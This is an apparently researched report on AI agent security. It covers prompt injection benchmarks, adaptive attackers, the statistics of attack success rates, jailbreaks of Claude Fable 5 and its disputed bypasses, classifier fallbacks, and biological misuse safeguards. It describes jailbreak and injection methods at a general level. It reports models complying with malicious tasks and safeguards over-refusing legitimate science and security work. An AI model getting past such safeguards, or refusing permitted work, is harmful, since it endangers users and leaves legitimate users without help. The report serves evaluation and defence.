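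The formula also overestimates the other published results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, which used very strong attacks. The table compares the formula's estimates with the reported rates.

| Model and test | Success rate for one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
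| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that successes cluster in a few scenarios. Suppose a test has ten scenarios, and attacks always work in one and never in the other nine. The success rate is 10 percent after one attempt and still 10 percent after 15, because trying again makes no difference in any scenario. Applying the formula to the average rate would give 79 percent after 15 attempts.

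Clustering could also explain Opus 5's result. The benchmark had 28 scenarios. If all the successes came from one of them, attempts in that scenario would have to succeed 5.6 percent of the time to produce an average of 0.2 percent. The chance of at least one success in fifteen attempts there would then be about 58 percent, which averages to 2.1 percent across all 28 scenarios. Other patterns would fit too, and any unevenness between scenarios makes the average lower than the formula predicts.

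Successful attacks were clustered in Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 attempts (0.54 percent) succeeded, all in the same scenario. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two-thirds of them.

The average is therefore a poor estimate of an individual user's risk. That risk is about 7.5 percent per attempt for someone whose work resembles the vulnerable scenario, and may be almost zero for everyone else.

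The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first, and an attacker may learn from each failure. On the other hand, Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system.

Attackers can also send the same message to many people instead of repeatedly attacking one target. Anthropic gives the example of a single email sent to a thousand inboxes. Many of the recipients' agents may run on the same model, so the attempts are not independent. The attack might fail against nearly all of them or succeed against a large share. The expected number of victims could be the same as with independent attempts, but a very large number of victims at once would be more likely.

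### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test runs a fixed list of attacks against a model. Developers can repeat it easily and use it to compare versions, but the people who wrote the attacks had not seen the defence being tested. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the attack.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

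A near-zero score on a static test is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker, because the defence may recognise only the attacks on the test's list. The 90 percent success rate may not apply to current products, though. They combine several defences with newer models, and outsiders may not be able to study them as closely as researchers can study a published defence.

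AgentDojo, introduced in 2024, was the standard test for agents before the current generation of benchmarks. It gives an agent tasks in simulated settings such as banking and office work, places attacks in the data that the agent's tools return, and measures task completion and attack success. Researchers can run adaptive attacks in it and still use it to compare defences, including CaMeL and PIPETTE. It is less useful for comparing leading models. Anthropic reports that Claude models have reached the top of most public prompt injection benchmarks. Neither Anthropic's prompt injection results for Opus 5 nor OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra include AgentDojo.

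Newer benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic retired Agent Red Teaming, an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, after its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Once every model scores close to 100 percent, developers can still use a test to check whether a new version is worse, but not to tell which of two good models is better.

Tests that developers call adaptive differ in what the attacker adapts to. For coding, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which trains it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the same scenarios against new models. Shade has therefore adapted to the scenarios but not to the newest model. Anthropic called its browser test adaptive in July 2026, but the attacks date from the time of Opus 4.7, so for newer models the test works more like a static one.

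Gray Swan later built a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Both versions were given the same scenarios and 200 attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended thinking.

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes on |
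|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

In coding, Opus 5 had the second-lowest attack success rate against the earlier attacker, at 2.68 percent, and the highest against the stronger one. The first rate was low partly because the earlier attacker was weak, so that result alone would have made Opus 5 look more resistant than it was.

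The probes, which check tool results for planted instructions, reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 by about 80 percent. But the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. For an attack that needs to work only once, such as stealing a password, the number of vulnerable scenarios matters more than the share of failed attempts.

Anthropic considers this a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have such favourable conditions. The attacker had trained on the exact test scenarios, and the test did not include the action classifier that auto mode adds to the probes. These are good reasons not to treat 90.93 percent as a forecast, but they apply equally to the earlier attacker, which had also trained on those scenarios and succeeded far less often. Anthropic plans to use the stronger attacker as its main coding test.

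### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark is the closest thing to a shared test, because both Anthropic and OpenAI report results from it. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It grew out of a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from Gray Swan, both institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

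In the competition, people planted text in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a code repository. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user. This definition is demanding but realistic, because a user who learns what happened may be able to cancel a payment or change a password. Gray Swan reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 percent of attempts. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

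For the version of the benchmark in the Opus 5 card, participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. They tried to steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments, all of which are serious and hard to reverse. After removing duplicates, Anthropic and its partners kept 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model, and the benchmark replays these. This selection makes the benchmark harder than the competition, where many attempts were presumably poor.

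The main score is the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, averaged over the scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic reported 2.0 percent for Opus 5, 2.6 percent for Mythos 5, 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent for Sonnet 5. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, scored 16.5 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 percent, and a single attempt on it succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 30.4 and 43.9 percent.

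In September, OpenAI reported a rate of 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, about two-thirds lower than the 27.0 percent it reported for Sol, the model Astra replaced. Sol's rate in Anthropic's card two months earlier was 20.0 percent, but OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks.

In its Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic also moved to a larger set of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. On this set, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent, Fable 5 scored 6.5 percent, and Opus 5 scored 4.8 percent, up from 2.0 percent on the smaller set. Fable 5.1 was weakest in graphical interfaces, where attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent in coding and never with other tools.

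### Comparing scores between developers

The table, which gives success rates for 15 attempts, shows why Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent are not enough to conclude that Astra is four times as vulnerable.

| Model | 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | 1,804 attacks, reported by Anthropic | 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – | 27.0% |
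| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |

The larger sets gave higher rates for both Opus 5 and Sol. Opus 5's 4.8 percent is the better figure to compare with Astra's 8.5 percent, and using it reduces the ratio of Astra's rate to Opus 5's from more than four to less than two.

Scores also can't be reliably converted from one set to another. Opus 5's rate was 2.4 times as high on the larger set as on the smaller one, while Sol's was 1.35 times as high. Dividing Astra's score by these factors gives an estimate of 3.5 or 6.3 percent on the smaller set. Opus 5 does better than Astra on either estimate, but the size of the gap depends on which factor is used.

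Even the tests with 1,804 and 1,810 attacks were not run under the same conditions. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. Gray Swan tested Claude models without protections designed for prompt injection, but with the classifiers that block dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This could put Claude models at a disadvantage, since competitors' models may have had protections that the Claude models were tested without.

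The blocking classifiers also complicate the results, because when one is triggered, an older Claude model answers in place of the new one. This happened in 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs on the Gray Swan benchmark, though it made little difference there. In the coding test with the earlier version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95 percent of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in 9.77 percent of those and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The published attack success rate of 9.26 percent therefore describes what a customer would experience, but it mostly measures Opus 4.8.

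These replacements probably also explain why the success rate Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in coding rose from 0.56 percent in July to 2.68 percent in the later card. The later test was the first to allow replacements, and Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the requests.

A benchmark can also be biased against models that were used to create it. Competitors tailor attacks to the models they target, so those models tend to do worse when Gray Swan replays the attacks. Anthropic noted in July that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score was not comparable for this reason, and in its later card it left out all models that the competitions had targeted. This makes the comparison fairer, but it omits the models that were tested against attacks tailored to them.

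Ordinary mistakes can also affect scores. Gray Swan discovered that some tests labelled "without thinking" had let the newest Claude models think before acting. In the corrected results for the computer-use test, Opus 5's rate without thinking was 3.57 percent, about nine times the original 0.39 percent.

Tests by different organisations can give different results for which model in a family is the most robust. TechRepublic reported that in OpenAI's own tests of planted text, attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, however, Luna was more than twice as vulnerable as Sol. OpenAI's attacks came from GPT-Red, while Gray Swan's came from people, and the models may have learned to resist one kind better than the other.

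Two Gray Swan tests can also give very different attack success rates for the same model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts in the public competition and 4.7 percent of single attempts on the earlier benchmark. The competition counted every attempt, including weak ones, and an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done, so a lower rate is unsurprising.

Some comparisons are still reasonable. Opus 5 and Sol faced the same 1,130 attacks, and Sol's rate was ten times as high, despite the possible disadvantage to Claude models. This is strong evidence that Opus 5 resisted attacks of this kind better than Sol did. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol is good evidence of improvement for the same reason. The evidence that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra is much weaker, because it comes from two separate tests whose results differ by a few percentage points.

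The best competing model in Anthropic's later card is Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2 percent. Astra's 8.5 percent is lower, so Astra was presumably not included, and Anthropic's lead over the best competitor may be smaller than the card suggests.

Comparisons also go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 have since replaced many of these models. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 again includes a section on prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the card in November. Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent may not hold for Fable 5.2, since robustness can fall between versions.

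For a fair comparison, one organisation would need to run the same attacks on every product, with the same number of attempts, both with and without each developer's normal safeguards. It would also need to report results for each scenario, since a model with one serious weakness can have the same average as a model with many slight ones.

### What zero successes can establish

OpenAI recently ran two tests of its dots in which no attack succeeded. The first used 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs. In the second, an adaptive attacker made 2,638 attempts in 100 chains of successive tries.

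A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeed with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*.

After *n* trials without a success, one can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If none of 300 emails succeeds, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

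For the tests of dots, the limit depends on what counts as a trial.

| Test | Unit | Number without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack emails | Email | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| Attack emails | Run | 100 | 3% |
| Adaptive attacks | Attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Adaptive attacks | Chain | 100 | 3% |

The limit of 0.018 percent per email is valid only if the emails were independent. Each run had 166 emails on average, and emails in the same run probably shared many conditions, such as the agent's instructions or the task. If those conditions made the agent cautious, it may have resisted all 166 for the same reason. Attempts in a chain are even less independent, because the attacker bases each one on the last.

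Suppose that 2 percent of users set up their dots so that almost any attack email works, perhaps by giving very permissive instructions. A test with 100 randomly chosen setups would have about a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including no vulnerable ones. In that case, the test would find no successes whether each run had 10 emails or 10,000. The table's limit of 0.018 percent would be far too low for the vulnerable users, but the limit of 3 percent of runs would still be correct.

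Counting runs can be too cautious if the emails within a run were very different. The right limit is probably somewhere between the two, depending on how much the runs and the emails varied. When that variation is unclear, counting runs or chains is safer. It is also more useful to someone whose agent will read thousands of emails and who wants to know whether any of them will succeed.

The adaptive test has far fewer attempts than the email test, but it is more informative than its size suggests because the attacker could learn from each failure. Attackers used this method to defeat most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Still, each chain had only about 26 attempts, while Anthropic allows 200 per scenario in its coding and computer-use tests.

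Neither limit covers attacks unlike those in the test. OpenAI released dots with some known weaknesses, so the success rate for all possible attacks is above zero. The rule of three accounts for chance in sampling, but not for a test attacker that never tries an approach that would work.

Anthropic's browser tests show that a perfect score can be followed by an occasional failure. Three models had perfect scores with auto mode in July. The later card covers 110 browser scenarios with ten attempts each. One of the 1,100 attacks succeeded against Fable 5 with auto mode on, after the session had switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic considered the scenario low in severity. Fable 5.1 had no failures, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.7 percent of scenarios.

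Reducing such a limit requires testing more scenarios rather than repeating the same ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, OpenAI would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, 30 times as many as it reported for dots.

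## Refusing and blocking harmful tasks

Misuse needs different defences from prompt injection because the harmful instruction comes from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey. Training a model to distrust web pages doesn't help. An action reviewer may find that the action matches the user's request, and the user will confirm it if asked. Often only the user's intent makes the task harmful, and the agent cannot see that intent.

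A security test of a company's network is hard for an agent to distinguish from an attack. Companies pay for such tests so that they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. The tester asks an agent to list the machines on the network, find the ones running outdated software, try a known weakness on one of them and write up the results. An intruder would ask for the same steps in the same order. The company has agreed to the test, but usually in a contract that the agent never sees. If the agent asks about permission, both the tester and the intruder will say they have it.

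Bayes' rule shows why reading the request more carefully doesn't solve the problem. The odds that a request comes from an intruder are

P(intruder | request) / P(tester | request) = [P(request | intruder) / P(request | tester)] × [P(intruder) / P(tester)].

If intruders and testers are equally likely to write a request, its wording doesn't help distinguish them. The developer can then block all requests of that kind, including those from testers, or use other information, such as the account's history. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 mostly sorts requests by subject, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also considers the account.

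### Refusing to act

Some requests are harmful no matter who makes them, such as a request for software to secretly monitor a partner's phone. Developers train models to refuse these, but refusing is more complicated for an agent than for a chatbot because the agent may already have acted. An agent could scan a network, copy a file of passwords and then write that it cannot help with hacking. A grader who read only the final message would count this as a refusal. A late refusal can also harm an honest user, for example if the agent stops halfway through changing firewall settings.

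In its agentic tests, OpenAI graded both GPT-6 Astra's actions and its final response. It based the tests on difficult examples from real use and found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harmful requests, such as requests for help committing fraud, and at avoiding harmful actions.

OpenAI wrote new rules on what ChatGPT agent should refuse to do, such as searching the web for personal data that people would expect to stay private. In tests, the agent refused 98.5 percent of privacy-invasive tasks and 97.0 percent of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling. It refused only 89.0 percent of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98 percent for the o3 version of Operator and 92 percent for the 4o version.

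Refusal rates are more informative when over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, is also measured. Anthropic measured both in Claude Code, using 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. It ran each prompt ten times. In a separate test, it gave agents that operate a computer 112 harmful tasks covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. Anthropic ran both tests without its classifiers.

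| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted coding requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | 85.71% |
| Opus 4.8 | 95.24% | 94.84% | 81.70% |
| Mythos Preview | 95.41% | 91.12% | 93.75% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% | 84.82% |

In coding, Mythos 5 failed to complete a permitted request in about 2 of 610 runs, compared with 31 for Opus 4.8. But it also complied with a malicious request in about 59 runs, compared with 29 for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 seems to trade some safety for helpfulness, though the test had only 61 distinct malicious prompts, so different behaviour on three or four of them could account for the whole increase. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on both measures, so models don't always have to trade one for the other.

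Mythos 5 failed to refuse 16 of the 112 harmful computer-use tasks, compared with 7 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing to start tasks without fully considering the harm, and that it sometimes compiled information about individuals. The test has no matching set of legitimate tasks, so Mythos Preview's higher refusal rate may partly reflect greater caution about all tasks, including legitimate ones. Mythos Preview also refused more permitted coding requests than any other model in the table, which supports this explanation.

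### Checks outside the model

Developers also put checks outside the model. For example, OpenAI blocks ChatGPT agent from certain websites, and these blocks work even if the user has convinced the model that the task is innocent. But they are crude, because a user can still have an agent build a file on a former partner using ordinary search engines and social networks.

OpenAI also monitors use through automated and human review, and acts against users who break its rules. Monitoring can reveal misuse that isn't evident from a single request. One network scan could easily be a security tester's work, but an account that scans 40 unrelated companies in a week looks much more like an intruder's. Monitoring can also help detect a harmful task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. A human reviewer can weigh the context before suspending an account, and OpenAI uses its investigators'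 findings to improve the automated checks.

Developers usually ban users only after some of the harm has happened, and a banned user may be able to open another account. Monitoring also requires developers to keep data that customers might want deleted. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' prompts and outputs for 30 days to study jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of the model because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

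### How Claude Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for vetted partners, but with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train another model). When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the same fallback.

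For cybersecurity, Anthropic checks requests in two stages. A probe, similar to the ones in auto mode, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The decision depends on the outputs of both. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long agentic tasks because these make widespread abuse possible.

The classifiers deliberately block dual-use work too, so they would probably flag the network test no matter who asked for it. The tester would then get help from Opus 4.8, which would be worse than Fable 5's help but better than none. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for such work, through a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

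The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin". If a classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, a small error would let one through. With a margin, a user who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

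Anthropic's safeguards against frontier AI development originally acted without informing the user. Attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so hiding these let Anthropic target them narrowly and release the model sooner. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), called this approach "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible fallbacks.

### How often the blocks work

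Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the agent had often done a fair amount of work first. In a real intrusion, it might have mapped part of the network by then.

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that tried to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It could take up to 400 turns, break a task into pieces and go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It completed 73 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. Anyone whom Fable 5 blocks can still use Opus 4.8, so the fallback mainly withholds the stronger model's extra ability, as Anthropic intended.

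Human testers had limited success. They looked for both task-specific jailbreaks and universal ones, which would unlock most or all hacking tasks at once.

- In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. They found two task-specific jailbreaks, both for simpler tasks.
- In a private competition on Fable 5 itself, none of 2,000 submissions succeeded.
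- Trajectory Labs used one strategy to get the protected Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Adapting it to the final safeguards took five days.
- Britain's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within hours that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the agent through several malicious steps, but not reliably through a long task.

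The institute's result is probably the most informative, because its testers worked on the final safeguards. Competition participants could not heavily automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which real attackers might do. The institute had failed to complete long tasks by the time Anthropic released the model, but this finding was interim because it was still working on its attack.

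### What the blocks cost legitimate users

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. As with Operator's monitor, most of the flags could be false alarms if real misuse is rare. For example, if the safeguards activated in 5 percent of sessions and one session in 1,000 were harmful, at least 98 percent of the affected sessions would be harmless.

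The average also hides large differences between fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agentic tasks, the figure was about 35 percent. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

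Vals AI also measured the effect of the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent when the questions it refused went to Opus 4.8, and 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered more than a third of the questions. A biologist using one of Anthropic's apps would have got some answers from a somewhat weaker model, while one using a developer's product without the fallback would often have got no answer.

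By contrast, Anthropic's own over-refusal test found that Fable 5, used without a system prompt, refused only 0.01 percent of sensitive but harmless requests. Those requests covered 16 policy areas, but presumably few resembled the technical science and security questions that trigger the new classifiers. A low rate on one set of prompts is therefore poor evidence of how much over-refusal affects a particular profession.

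Developers can reduce these drawbacks after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The later Claude Opus 5 also passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but less often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its restrictions and obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Pliny posted screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, accepted that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

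According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, a well-known weakness of language models, but that this does not disable the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no case of someone bypassing the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

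On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

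Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow potential jailbreak and argued that recalling models on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases. In later tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not paid for it. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quoted, she described the result as "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

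The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic considered the reported bypass minor, but by then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

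The dispute was partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic replied to Pliny that a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic used the word for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and distinguished minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones and universal ones. By this broader definition, people had certainly jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic accepted that the Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard, and had itself reported the AI Security Institute's jailbreak in its system card.

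No public evidence shows that anyone used either method to get dangerous help from Fable 5 that weaker models could not give. But most of the evidence that the outputs were harmless comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in getting its product back on sale. Pliny's screenshots don't establish which model wrote each answer, since the product hands some requests to Opus 4.8. An output that a weaker model can also produce gives an attacker little, but the same technique might still have worked on a harder task. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

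To make such arguments easier to settle, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. A government that disagreed with the score would have to say which of the four judgements it disputed.

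### How GPT-6 Astra treats different users

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI guards against misuse with the model's refusals, classifiers that check requests, and later investigation of suspicious use.

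OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are the fixed jailbreak tests in the system card, the comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI had attacker models write those prompts to defeat earlier models. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the card's prompts from an attacker it had not used in training.

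OpenAI's 8.5 percent is not comparable to the 5 percent of tasks that Anthropic's automated attacker completed on Fable 5, because OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the surrounding classifiers, while Anthropic's figure includes the effect of its classifiers.

OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can adjust how readily the model refuses. For accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of dual-use requests, and the monitoring system considers more context. Astra might therefore help one user look for weaknesses in a network and refuse another who asked in the same words. This spares most users the stricter rules, but it depends on OpenAI judging accounts correctly. OpenAI could mistake an intruder with a new account for a harmless user, or treat a professional tester as dangerous for asking about attacks every day.

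Vetted access is meant to help with the second problem. OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, where defenders face fewer refusals than ordinary users. OpenAI expected the safeguards to be more disruptive at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

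Vetting adds information missing from the request, but it only partly solves the network test case. It can establish that a user is a security professional, but the test's legality depends on whether this particular company agreed to it. A vetted tester can still mistype an address and scan a stranger's network, or deliberately misuse approved access. Developers could reduce both risks by having the network's owner confirm which machines the agent may test and having software outside the model block tests on any others.

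## How biological misuse is defined and blocked

A vaccine researcher and someone trying to build a biological weapon may need some of the same help. Because the worst outcomes in biology are so severe, developers are willing to block many requests that could serve either purpose. They have also explained in unusual detail how they decide that a model is dangerous, which requests they restrict and how their safeguards work together.

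### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, classifies a model as High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The framework requires OpenAI to have extra safeguards in place for such a model. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High capability even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition.

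OpenAI's earlier models had come close to the threshold, and the agent was a little better. The company argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model past the threshold. Because the potential harm was severe, it chose to act as though the agent had crossed it.

The premise about small gains addresses a weakness in comparing each new model only with the one before it. A company could find no clear increase in danger for ten releases in a row, even though the tenth model is far more capable than the first.

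A simple formula shows why severity matters. Extra safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the model is above the threshold, *H* is the expected harm if it is above the threshold and unprotected, *r* is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *C* is their cost, including the legitimate work they block. If *H* is enormous, even a small *p* can justify the safeguards. But the same reasoning could then justify restricting almost any model, so the argument needs some evidence that *p* is more than negligible.

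Some of that evidence came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It gave the agent ten hard questions that required finding information in particular scientific papers. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. An agent no better than o3 would have had about a 5 percent chance of getting four or more right. SecureBio also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. On 15 hard virology questions that depended less on searching, the agent did no better than o3. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from finding and combining published research, an ability SecureBio thought would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

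OpenAI's own tests gave mixed results. In a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's other models but below 42 percent, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. In a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, all the models scored above 63 percent, the 80th percentile for PhD experts.

Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a "helpful-only" version of the agent, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. They also thought some of the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. They considered the real threat to be a resourceful, persistent novice.

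The High capability definition is about novices, but the strongest evidence was about people with some training, so OpenAI's decision looks more precautionary than the test scores alone might suggest. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) later strengthened the case for that decision. It found that language models greatly raised novices' scores on computer-based biology tasks, often to expert level or above, and that the models' safeguards did little to hinder the novices. The results don't show whether the same novices could do the laboratory work.

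### The threat model

OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology to develop a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm and how. It covers two main pathways: the AI model could help a novice obtain or create a known biological threat and use it, or help an expert create, modify and use one. The High capability definition mentions only novices, but outside experts raised concerns about the second pathway, and OpenAI added protections against it before launch. Because that pathway involves experts, the objection that novices lack laboratory skill does not apply to it.

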